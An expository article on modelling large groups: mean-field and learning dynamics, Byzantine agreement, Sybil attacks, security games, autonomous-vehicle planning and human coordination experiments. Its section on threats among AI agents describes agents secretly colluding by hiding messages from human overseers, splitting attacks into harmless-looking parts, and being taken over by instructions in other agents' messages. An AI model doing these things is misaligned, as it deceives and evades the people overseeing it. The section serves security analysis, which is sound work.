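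The behavior of a large crowd can be predicted if the actors are similar, affect each other only through the crowd's overall distribution, and make their random choices independently. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) explains that the actors' randomness then balances out as their number grows, so the crowd stays close to a predictable path over any fixed period. No single actor is large enough to move the crowd. *Shaping Large Population Agent Behaviors Through Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2021) proves that if *n* identical actors all use the mean-field policy, an actor can gain at most on the order of 1/√*n* by departing from it. Making the crowd 100 times larger cuts this limit to about a tenth.

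Streets mix several kinds of actor. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) shows that with several groups, the error of a mean-field approximation depends on the size of each group and on how sensitive outcomes are to that group. An average may describe thousands of pedestrians well, but not three buses, and one bus blocking a junction affects everybody.

Errors can also build up over time. In simulations for *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010), the error was sometimes high with 50 players and accumulated, but was much smaller with 1,000. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (2024) constructs a game in which adding players reduces the error far less. At equilibrium the players split evenly between two places, but a small surplus at either place tends to grow. With *n* players, chance makes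 the split uneven by about 1/√*n*, and the proven minimum for the average gap then grows fivefold every two steps. With a million players, the gap starts at around one in a thousand but is no longer small after about nine steps. Having 25 times as many players would delay this by only two steps.

Mean-field predictions are safest over short periods and where people respond smoothly to small changes in the crowd. *Convergence of large population games to mean field games* (2020) proves that the equilibria of finite games approach the mean-field equilibrium under similar conditions: smooth payoffs, a form of convexity and a short enough horizon. A shock that hits everyone, such as a fire alarm, makes the distribution itself random, and adding more people does not remove that randomness.

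### Learning in random games

People can't follow an equilibrium policy unless they find it first. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, asked whether players who learn from experience would settle on one. Each of *p* players keeps a score *Q* for every action and updates it after each round:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + u_i(t)$$

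Here *u*ᵢ is the average payoff that action *i* would have earned against the others' current policies. The *memory loss* α sets how fast old payoffs lose weight. At α = 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about 35 per cent as much as a new one. Players then choose by the quantal response formula, with these scores in place of expected payoffs and an *intensity of choice* β in place of λ.

The ratio α/β matters most. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 more than the other in every round. The gap between their scores settles at 1/α. If β is 0.1, a player ends up choosing the better action 73 per cent of the time when α is 0.1, and 99.995 per cent of the time when α is 0.01. Players with long memories (small α) can therefore end up choosing an action almost every time because of a small, steady advantage, which gives everyone else much more to react to.

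Sanders and colleagues drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed. The parameter Γ sets how far the players' interests conflict. At Γ = −1 the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero, at Γ = 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated, and at Γ = *p* − 1, where *p* is the number of players, everyone receives the same payoff.

When α/β was large, the players converged on the same policies wherever they started. When it was small and their interests were aligned, they converged on policies that depended on where they started. When it was small and their interests conflicted, their policies cycled or became *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in starting point grow until long-range prediction is impossible. This happened even though the learning rule contains no randomness. In some three-player games, the probability of a single action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

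For many players with conflicting interests, the boundary between convergence and instability lies near

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \sqrt{e\,(p-1)},$$

where *e* is about 2.718. This is 5.2 for 11 players and 16.5 for 101. As *p* grows without limit, any fixed combination of memory loss and intensity of choice ends up on the unstable side.

An outside observer might still be able to predict players who never settle on fixed strategies. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied the two-player version with 50 actions per player. They note that a careful observer could learn to predict a cycle, or chaos that involves only a few independent quantities, by looking for similar moments in the past. With many independent quantities, similar moments are too rare for this to work. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on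 past data.

### How far the result reaches

The finding that convergence disappears rests mostly on calculation. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated only two to five players. For five players with four actions each, the calculated boundary of the unstable region was too high. The calculation assumes an unlimited number of actions. In the preprint of the same paper, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) acknowledge that they studied only one family of learning rules.

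Sanders and colleagues also make a less obvious assumption about how strongly players react. As a game grows, each action's average payoff covers more combinations of other players' choices, so the averages become more alike. The model therefore multiplies the intensity of choice by the square root of the number of combinations. With four actions per player, the multiplier is 2 for two players and 16 for five. Without this scaling, the same formula implies that extra players would make convergence easier, because everyone would choose almost at random.

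Some evidence suggests that the learning rule is realistic. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values that other researchers had fitted to laboratory experiments and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used small games.

Random payoffs are harder to defend for a street, where rules and habits give people stable reasons to prefer one action. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*, studied how such preferences affect learning. In their model, many players have two actions each, and each player plays a separate small game with every other player. Without built-in preferences, learning converges if α/β is above

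$$\frac{(1+\Gamma)\,\sigma}{2},$$

where σ is the overall scale of a player's payoffs and Γ here runs from −1 (opposed interests) to 1 (shared interests). With σ = 1 and Γ = −0.5, the threshold is 0.25. In a simulation with 100 players, a ratio of 0.3 led everyone to choose at random, and a ratio of 0.1 led to endless fluctuation. When players had moderate preferences of their own, learning converged even at 0.2.

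This threshold doesn't depend on the number of players, because Chan and Galla shrink the payoffs of each small game as the group grows. If these payoffs stayed the same size, σ would rise with the square root of the number of opponents, and the threshold for 10,000 players would be about ten times that for 100. Extra learners seem to make convergence harder mainly when each one raises the others' stakes.

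Chan and Galla also let some players sit out a round, while the rest always had to play. When playing carried a cost, raising the share of players who could sit out first destabilised learning, then stabilised it again at high shares. These players also seemed to take part less often as their share rose.

### When everyone learns at once

A driver who picks a road based on last month's delays is using data about other drivers' old policies. If those drivers are learning too, their policies have changed since then, and her change of road gives them new data to learn from. Retraining, which settled down in the crossing example based on Perdomo and colleagues' work, then has no fixed target. Forgetting old data faster keeps her estimates current but makes them noisier.

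Conflicting interests aren't necessary for this to go wrong. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) studies a *congestion game*, in which drivers choose between two roads that both get slower as they fill. All of them want to avoid traffic. If a share *x* takes the first road today, the share tomorrow is

$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a(x-b)}}.$$

*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) gives the condition for convergence as *a* ≤ 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where *a* is the number of drivers multiplied by how strongly each reacts to a delay, and *b* is the share of drivers on the first road at equilibrium. For *b* = 0.4, the limit on *a* is 8.3.

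Suppose each driver's reaction strength is 0.01 and half of them start on each road. With 500 drivers, *a* is 5, and the share on the first road goes from 50 per cent to 38 per cent, then settles at 40 per cent. With 2,000 drivers, *a* is 20, and the share goes from 50 per cent to 12 per cent, then 97 per cent, then less than 0.1 per cent. Drivers follow the same rule in both cases, but more drivers cause longer delays. Because everyone reacts to the same delay at the same time, their choices are correlated even though they don't communicate, and the next day the delay is on the other road.

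Large crowds end up alternating between two states if the equilibrium is an even split, and eventually become chaotic if it is uneven. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) shows that variety in the population alone does not prevent this. In its model, drivers start with different habits and learn at different speeds. The population converges if everyone learns slowly enough, but becomes chaotic if everyone learns fast enough and the two roads have different travel times for the same traffic. An example with 999 types of driver was still chaotic after 20,000 rounds.

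Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average share of drivers on each road always approaches its equilibrium value over time, even when the daily shares are chaotic. A planner could use this average to decide how wide to build the roads, but an ambulance dispatcher could not use it to predict tomorrow's traffic. Drivers spend more time in traffic than they would at equilibrium, because on most days most of them are on whichever road is slow.

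Memory loss can make the swings regular without removing them. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added it to the two-road model with *b* = 0.4. With no memory loss, stronger reactions led to chaos. With a memory loss of 0.25, chaos began only at much stronger reactions, and with 0.5 the worst outcome was a regular switch between two states. Chaos is still possible if the equilibrium is too uneven, which at a memory loss of 0.5 means that it puts fewer than a third of drivers on one of the roads. Any crowd also becomes unstable if it is large enough or reacts strongly enough. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* also describes cycles and chaos despite memory loss in games like rock-paper-scissors.

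*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) proves that chaos at high demand occurs under a wider family of learning rules. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*, find chaos among people who copy others or compare payoffs, if they revise their choices in large enough steps. The same kind of game converges reliably when choices change continuously. This suggests that giving drivers new information in small amounts and at different times would help more than giving all of them a better forecast each morning.

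According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), the standard proofs of convergence in congestion games divide the learning rate by the greatest possible congestion. The proofs therefore apply to a large population only if each actor barely reacts to the delays it experiences. If actors respond at a rate suited to those delays, common learning algorithms become chaotic.

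Metaxas and Sapsis add a rare accident on one of the roads. All drivers share a belief about how likely it is and update that belief from a common signal. In this version, drivers' choices can return to equilibrium after a small disturbance but cycle or become chaotic if they start further from it. A few weeks of stable traffic would therefore not show that a road network will remain stable after a large disruption.

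### When the number of actors is unknown

All these models fix the size of the crowd, but a car approaching a corner doesn't know how many people are behind the parked van. In 1998 the economist Roger Myerson introduced *Poisson games*, in which the number of players is itself random. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly *k* players is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

This assumption simplifies the mathematics. If each player independently steps out with probability *q*, the number who step out also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean μ*q*, and is independent of the number who wait. With 20 people expected and *q* = 0.1, the chance that nobody steps out is 13.5 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent if there are exactly 20. Not knowing how many people there are matters more when most of them step out. At *q* = 0.9, the standard deviation of the number stepping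 out is 4.2, compared with 1.3 with exactly 20 people.

In a Poisson game, a player also expects as many other players as an outside observer expects in total. Someone at the kerb has evidence that the crowd is large, since large crowds contain more people who could be her, but she doesn't count herself among the others. These two corrections cancel exactly, so if an outside observer expects 20 people, she expects 20 others.

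The Poisson distribution probably understates the uncertainty for real crowds. It applies when people arrive independently, and with 10,000 people expected, its standard deviation is only 100. But if a nearby concert may have just ended, making crowds of 5,000 and 15,000 equally likely, the standard deviation is about 5,000.

Even a correct distribution of crowd sizes may not be enough to predict what the crowd will do. Suppose a car will stop for a group but not for one person. A pedestrian gains 3 by stepping out if at least one other person does too, loses 5 if she steps out alone, and gets 0 if she waits. She should go if she expects more than about one other person to step out. With 20 people expected, there is one equilibrium in which everybody goes and another in which everybody waits.

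## Models of malicious actors

People's unpredictable actions partly cancel out in a large crowd, but an attacker's don't, because the attacker chooses the time and place where they do the most damage. Suppose a car has three sensors and acts on any reading that at least two of them share. If each sensor fails independently on 1 per cent of journeys, two or more fail on about 0.03 per cent. But an attacker who can disable two sensors will do so deliberately, at the busiest junction on the route, so the 0.03 per cent figure doesn't predict how often that will happen.

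Past frequencies also depend on past defences. A warehouse door that no burglar has ever forced may have the best lock, so its record is a poor reason to remove the lock. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) points out that software trained on ordinary traffic similarly underestimates the probability of jaywalking and running red lights, because these are rare and often look unlike anything in the training data.

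A defence that works well against random faults can fail completely against an attacker. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a simple way for computers to sign messages. The sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number, divides by a power of two and uses the remainder as the signature. If the secret is 7 and the divisor is 16, the message 3 gets the signature 5, since 21 is 16 plus 5. A broken computer that sends random numbers would produce the right signature one time in 16, and almost never if the divisor were large. But anyone who sees the message 3 with the signature 5 can work out that the secret is 7 and then sign anything, and a larger divisor makes this only slightly harder. Lamport and colleagues therefore offer the scheme only for random malfunctions, and refer readers who face a "malicious intelligence" to cryptography.

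### Reaching agreement when some participants lie

*Byzantine fault tolerance* is the ability of a group of computers to agree even if some of them behave arbitrarily, including by lying. Lamport and colleagues explain it with a story about generals. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who can send any message to anyone. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's. At a crossing, the commander could be a roadside transmitter that tells automated cars which street goes first.

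If one of three generals is a traitor, they can't guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that loyal lieutenants take the same action. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the order he received was "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 can't distinguish these cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander orders him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

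Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant, so the true order is the majority even if the traitor lies. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders honestly. They all end up with the same three orders and therefore make the same decision. For example, if the orders are "attack", "attack" and "retreat", they all attack.

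In general, a group with *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 members. To see why six generals can't cope with two traitors, suppose that they could. Three generals could then use the same method, each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would still work, but we know that three generals can't cope with one traitor. The same argument works for any *f*. Lamport and colleagues also prove that approximate agreement, such as agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes, takes just as many generals.

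Their method for larger groups repeats the exchange of reports in several rounds, so the number of messages grows quickly. It can take up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *f* − 1) messages for *n* generals, *f* of them traitors. That is 6 messages for four generals with one traitor, 120 for seven with two, and 3,024 for ten with three.

With signatures that nobody can forge, a group no longer needs 3*f* + 1 members. If a traitorous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, realise that the commander is a traitor and follow a rule they agreed beforehand, such as retreating. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor among them, and with enough rounds of messages the method works for any number of traitors.

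This model assumes nothing about what the attackers want, and it allows them to know the whole method and work together. But without signatures, the model requires a reliable limit on the number of attackers. It also requires that messages between honest members arrive, that recipients know who sent them, and that everyone notices when an expected message is missing.

The limit on the number of traitors is hard to justify when all the members run the same software. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of seven identical cars has probably found it in all seven, so the number of traitors can jump from zero to seven. Agreement also doesn't make an order correct, since every car will agree on the same mistake if the roadside transmitter has a faulty sensor.

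### One attacker with many identities

A system of ten cars can tolerate three liars. If one of the ten is an attacker posing as five cars, the other nine exchange messages with what seem to be five cars, making 14 in total. Fourteen cars can tolerate only four liars, so one attacker with five identities can defeat a system that was supposed to withstand three attackers.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, gives the general rule that if a system can tolerate a share φ of false identities and each attacker can present *g* identities, the system can tolerate only a share φ/*g* of attackers. If φ is one-third and *g* is 10, that share is about 3 per cent.

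One possible defence is to require computing work for each identity, for example by setting a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. An attacker with 50 times as much computing power can still pass as 50 participants. Everyone must also receive the puzzles at the same moment, because otherwise one ordinary computer can solve them in turn and pass as any number of participants. If existing members vouch for new ones, an attacker who controls enough members can approve more false identities. Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority, a large network can prevent the attack only under conditions that no real network meets, such as nearly equal resources for everyone.

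Signatures alone don't help, because an attacker can create a new valid signature for each false identity. The cars would still agree under the signed version of the generals' method, but the false ones could outvote the real ones on whether the road is clear. Vehicle registration offices could issue one signing key per car, but AI agents are harder to count because one person can run thousands of copies.

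### Guarding against an attacker who watches

A *security game* uses information about the attacker's aims to decide where limited protection will do the most good, whereas Byzantine fault tolerance treats all liars alike, whatever their aims. The defender moves first by choosing how often to guard each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not where the guard will be on a particular day, and then picks the best target. Game theorists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

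Suppose there is one guard and two targets, worth 6 and 3 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. If the guard covers a target with probability *c*, the attacker's expected gain from attacking it is (1 − *c*) times its unguarded value.

| Chance that the guard is at the first target | Gain from attacking the first | Gain from attacking the second | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
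| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Guarding the first target two-thirds of the time is best, because any change makes one of the two targets more attractive to the attacker. The guard has to choose at random each day. If the guard instead follows a fixed rotation of two days at the first target and one at the second, an attacker who knows the rotation will go to the first target on the third day and gain 6.

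Past attacks are also a bad guide to where to put the guard. If the guard has split time evenly between the two targets, all the attacks so far will have been on the first target. Moving the guard there permanently would shift the attacks to the second target and leave the attacker's gain at 3.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Los Angeles airport has used such a model since 2007 to randomise its road checkpoints, and that the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to assign its officers. This is good evidence that organisations can put the schedules into practice, but weaker evidence that the schedules deter attacks, because attacks on airports are too rare for a useful comparison of before and after.

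The defender has to know what the attacker wants, and small errors can greatly increase the defender's losses. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards. Under the best plan, the attacker expects to gain 0 at every target, but the defender expects to lose 0.5 if the first target is attacked and 4.7 if the fourth is. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that suits the defender, which is the first. Normally the defender can ensure this by guarding that target slightly less. But this plan is based on the fourth target being worth 10 to the attacker when unguarded. If it is really worth 10.5, the attacker will choose it, and the defender's expected loss will be about nine times what was planned.

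One way to deal with this is to model several types of attacker, as in the Bayesian games described earlier. *Playing games for security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact method for solving such games. In the two-target example, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker is a saboteur who values the first target at 3 and the second at 6. The best plan is still to guard the first target two-thirds of the time. But the saboteur would then attack the second target and gain 4, so the attacker's average gain across both types rises from 2 to 2.4.

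Some attackers don't plan carefully. Sinha and colleagues report models of poachers in wildlife reserves that allow for mistakes, including the quantal response model. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) added the effect of experience. In its model, attackers favour places similar to those where they have succeeded and avoid places similar to those where they have failed. This makes past attacks useful again as evidence of how attackers learn.

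The assumption that the attacker can observe the defender's probabilities seems to matter less than the assumption about aims. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the defender's best plan is the same whether or not the attacker can observe these probabilities, if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Even without this condition, exceptions were extremely rare in the paper's tests, but they were fairly common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

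### Planning for the worst case

A car often can't estimate what an attacker wants, or even whether there is one. *Worst-case planning* avoids the question. The designer lists the behaviours *B* that the car should be ready for, and the car chooses the plan *a* whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$\min_{a}\;\max_{b \in B}\; C(a,b)$$

Here *C*(*a*, *b*) is the cost of plan *a* if the others do *b*. The formula needs no probabilities, and the attackers' number, aims and knowledge matter only insofar as they affect what the attackers can do. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of *B*. It may not hold if *B* leaves out the attacker's actual move, but if *B* includes every physically possible move, such as an oncoming car swerving across the line at the last moment, no driving plan is safe and the car stays parked.

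*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) builds the list automatically, using a generative model to sample dangerous paths that another vehicle might take near a junction. The planner finds the sequence of actions that maximizes the smallest distance to any of these paths at any moment, carries out the first action, and repeats the calculation. The paper uses a standard model of ordinary driving for the other vehicle, so the list covers dangerous situations with ordinary drivers better than deliberate attempts to cause a crash. The generative model also can't produce new samples once the vehicles are very close to the junction, so the planner reuses the last batch just when an attacker would gain most from a sudden change.

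Another way to limit the list is to allow for only a few types of driver. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection*, Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) simulated four vehicles at a crossing. Some obeyed the right of way, some initially claimed priority but could back down, some always claimed priority, and some accelerated and braked at random. Each vehicle except the random ones predicted the others' behaviour from an assumed order of priority. When these predictions failed, most of the predicting vehicles looked for the order that best fitted what they had just observed. They were slower to accept a new order if it would let them accelerate more.

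No collisions occurred in 2,000 simulations in which one driver always claimed priority. Vehicles got through slightly faster on average than when everyone obeyed the rules, probably because the other three drivers no longer had to work out who should go first. Collisions happened only when one driver behaved randomly, in 0.4 per cent of simulations that began from a standstill and 1.1 per cent of those that began with the vehicles moving.

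The rule-breaking vehicles that Pruekprasert and colleagues call malicious were not trying to cause harm. A driver who always claims priority is self-interested but still wants to avoid a crash, and is therefore easy to predict. Real collision rates would probably be higher even without an attacker, because the simulated vehicles could brake at 50 metres per second squared, about five times as hard as an ordinary car can.

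### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Zhao and Soatto object that worst-case planners give little or no weight to normal behaviour, and so drive too cautiously when nobody is attacking. They propose mixing a normal prediction with a hostile one. Both come from a model trained on normal traffic, but for the hostile prediction they steer the model towards paths that would collide with the plan the car is considering, as if the other road user could read that plan. The car then minimises its average cost, with weight *w* on the hostile prediction and 1 − *w* on the normal one.

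As an invented example, suppose a collision is as bad as a delay of 10,000 seconds, and a normal driver would never cause a collision.

| Plan | Delay | Chance of collision with a hostile driver | Average cost at *w* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 s | 50% | 50 s |
| Slow down | 2 s | 1% | 3 s |
| Wait | 10 s | 0% | 10 s |

A worst-case planner waits, because slowing down still leaves some chance of a collision, while a planner that ignores hostile drivers goes. If the weight on hostile drivers is between about 0.0004 and 0.08, a planner that mixes the two slows down, which removes nearly all the risk for a fifth of the delay. With a higher weight it waits, and with a lower one it goes. How well the mixture works therefore depends on the weight, which the designer sets in Zhao and Soatto's method without estimating how common attackers are. They report that their planner handled jaywalkers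 and a driver running a red light without becoming overly cautious, but these tests represent careless road users better than an attacker who studies the car for weeks.

One approach is to estimate the chance that another driver is malicious from how they drive. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, Li, Hua and Sun (2024) estimate this from the other vehicle's position and speed, and reward the automated car for accelerating less when malice seems likely. They simulated one encounter, in which another car turned left across the automated car's path at 10 per cent over the speed limit without giving way. With a game-theory model alone, the automated car almost stopped. When it also estimated the chance of malice and gave more weight to safety as a collision came closer, its speed never fell below about 2.5 metres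 per second.

This is some evidence that such estimates can reduce unnecessary braking, but it comes from a single encounter with an attacker who did not try to hide. Li and colleagues also assume that the vehicles know each other's payoffs and share their speeds and positions by radio, though a real attacker could send false data.

The more basic problem is that attackers can disguise their intent. Suppose one driver in 100,000 is hostile, and speeding towards the junction is 100 times as common among hostile drivers as among normal ones. After seeing a car speed, the planner should raise *w* to about 0.001, which is high enough to make it slow down. But if the attacker drives normally until the last second, *w* stays at 0.00001 and the planner goes ahead. An attacker who knows about the estimate has good reason to drive this way.

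The criticism of excessive caution is fair for most daily traffic, but estimating malice only partly addresses it. It would be safer to let suspicious behaviour raise the weight but never let normal behaviour lower it below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 0.01, the car would lose 2 seconds at every encounter like the one in the table. That delay seems reasonable at a blind junction where a crash could kill someone, but too long for a delivery robot at walking pace.

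### Threats among AI agents

All three models are harder to apply when the participants are AI agents that write to each other in ordinary language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) classifies threats that arise or grow when agents interact. Agents may secretly collude, for example by hiding messages in posts that look innocent to a human overseer. Many agents may attack together, each doing a part that looks harmless on its own. Leaks of private data, disinformation, corrupted training data and ways around safety rules can spread from agent to agent. Attackers can also avoid detection by spreading their activity across many agents.

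Compromise that spreads between agents is a particular problem for Byzantine fault tolerance, which assumes a limit on the number of traitors. A group of ten agents can tolerate three traitors, but if one agent is compromised and each compromised agent takes over one more per round, there are four after two rounds. The generals' story also assumes that a loyal general keeps following the method, whatever messages arrive. An AI agent may treat text in a message as an instruction, so reading a traitor's message could turn the agent into a traitor. Schroeder de Witt notes that the trade-offs between security and performance are still unknown for agents that communicate freely in natural language.

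Coordinated attacks are hard to handle with security games or worst-case planning. A security game's plan is less reliable when an attacker can hit several targets at once. A worst-case planner would have to list combinations of actions by many agents, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of joint actions at a crossing. Monitoring each agent separately doesn't help much if no single agent does anything suspicious.

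Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva write in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that criminals or states are highly likely to try to exploit exchanges between agents. They expect attempts to trick agents into revealing sensitive information, spread viruses and disinformation, and commit sabotage. The knock-on effects of an attack would be hard to predict because the agents depend on each other in ways that are difficult to trace. The essay is a forecast rather than a record of incidents, and it also describes failures that could happen without an attacker.

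The essay identifies a gap in testing that makes such forecasts hard to check. At the time, most safety evaluations took place inside a single company, and no framework required or enabled companies to test how their agents behave with competitors' agents. It proposes secure, neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact. Such tests would need hostile participants as well as cooperative ones, and the hostile ones would have to adapt to the defences, since a fixed set of attacks would measure only how well the agents handle past attacks.

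## What experiments with people show

Experimenters study what people expect of each other by paying them according to a rule that all participants know, then changing the size of the group or replacing a human partner with a machine.

### One cautious person is enough

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put groups of 14 to 16 students in a game where everyone wants the same outcome. In each round, every student privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, and earned, in dollars,

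$$0.60 + 0.20\,m - 0.10\,e,$$

where *e* is the student's own number and *m* is the lowest number in the group. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, compares this to a team whose laziest member creates a bottleneck, so that the others waste any extra effort. The students couldn't talk to each other, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest number.

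| Own number | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any outcome in which all students choose the same number is an equilibrium, and everyone earns most if that number is 7. But the students' choices varied widely at first and quickly fell. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of them were choosing 1. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* that the lowest number chosen never exceeded 4 in any of the seven groups, and in two groups it was 1 in every round.

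Choosing 1 can be sensible even for a student who is very confident that each classmate will choose 7. Suppose the student thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1, and let *p* be the chance that all of them choose 7. Choosing 7 then pays 1.30*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) dollars on average, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70, so 7 is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If each of the others independently chooses 7 with probability 0.95, *p* is 0.95 with one partner but only 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, with fourteen. Choosing 4 pays $1.00 if all the others choose 7 and $0.40 otherwise, so it too is better than choosing 1 only if *p* is above one half.

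Playing more rounds then makes the outcome worse. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10, but would have earned $0.70 by choosing 1. If she expects the next round to be similar, she will choose 1 too. Crawford's explanation of the results relies on this kind of learning, in which people use earlier rounds to predict what the others will do.

The students did understand the game. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84 per cent of the students chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent had chosen it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

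Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached 7 within seven rounds. But among those who got a new partner every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. The calculation gives the same threshold of one half in both cases, so the number of other players can't be the whole explanation. A student with a fixed partner has another reason to choose 7, because it may encourage the partner to do the same next time.

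The payoff rule matters as much as the size of the group. In a companion experiment that Van Huyck and his co-authors published in 1991, people in groups of nine earned more the closer their number was to the group's median, and more still if that median was high. With three minor exceptions, every group settled within ten rounds on the equilibrium set by its own first median. One cautious person can bring down a group's minimum but can barely move its median. A junction that one hesitant driver can block is more like the minimum game, while the speed of traffic on a motorway is more like the median game. An observer needs to see the first round of the median game to predict the rest, whereas large groups in the minimum game ended up at the bottom wherever they started.

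Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024), in *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, found a similar effect of group size among 718 Austrians aged 9 to 18. Each played one round in a pair and one in a group of five. A safe option always paid 8 points. If everyone in the group chose the risky option, it paid 9 points in one version and 13 in another. Otherwise it paid 1. More players took the risk in pairs than in groups of five, and raising the reward made a clear difference only in pairs. This fits the same calculation, because with the higher reward, a player in a pair needs to be only 58 per cent sure that the partner will take the risk, while a player in a group of five needs to be 87 per cent sure of each of the other four. Age had no consistent effect on who took the risk.

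### Getting a group out of the trap

Letting people announce their intentions helps less than one might expect. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann in which people in groups of nine could each say what number they planned to choose. Only one of the eight groups chose 7 in all eight rounds. Roberto Weber tested another approach, starting with pairs, who coordinate easily, and adding people slowly.

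Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested outside advice on 210 students in Auckland. Each student received a sheet advising them to choose the number that was best for the group, though nobody had to follow it. In groups with fixed members, the advice worked if an assistant also read it aloud, so that everyone knew the others had heard it. In groups whose members changed each round, it didn't work without an additional bonus for success.

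A traffic light works partly like the message read aloud, because each driver knows that the others can see it. But the people at a junction change all the time, as they did in the groups where a message alone was not enough. The light probably works as well as it does because drivers also face fines and have long experience of others obeying it.

### Dilemmas with more players

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, unlike in the minimum-effort game, each player gains by letting the other down. Suppose two players earn 30 each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the cooperator earns nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

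Cooperation can earn a player more than defection if the players are likely to meet again. Suppose each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and a player can choose either to always defect or to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. The table shows the average total earnings.

| Own policy | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
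|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Trying to cooperate is therefore worthwhile if the partner is at least 27 per cent likely to cooperate too. Now suppose there are three other players and cooperation succeeds only if all of them cooperate. If they decide independently, each has to be at least 65 per cent likely to cooperate. But if the three will all make the same choice, 27 per cent is still enough.

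*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested these two ways of thinking about a group in repeated dilemmas with two or four players. The results supported the calculation that treats decisions as independent. Going from two to four players greatly reduced long-run cooperation. When the experimenters also lowered the gain from defecting by just enough to keep the calculated risk the same, cooperation didn't change significantly. This is stronger evidence than a difference between small and large groups, because the calculation correctly predicted how much one change would offset the other.

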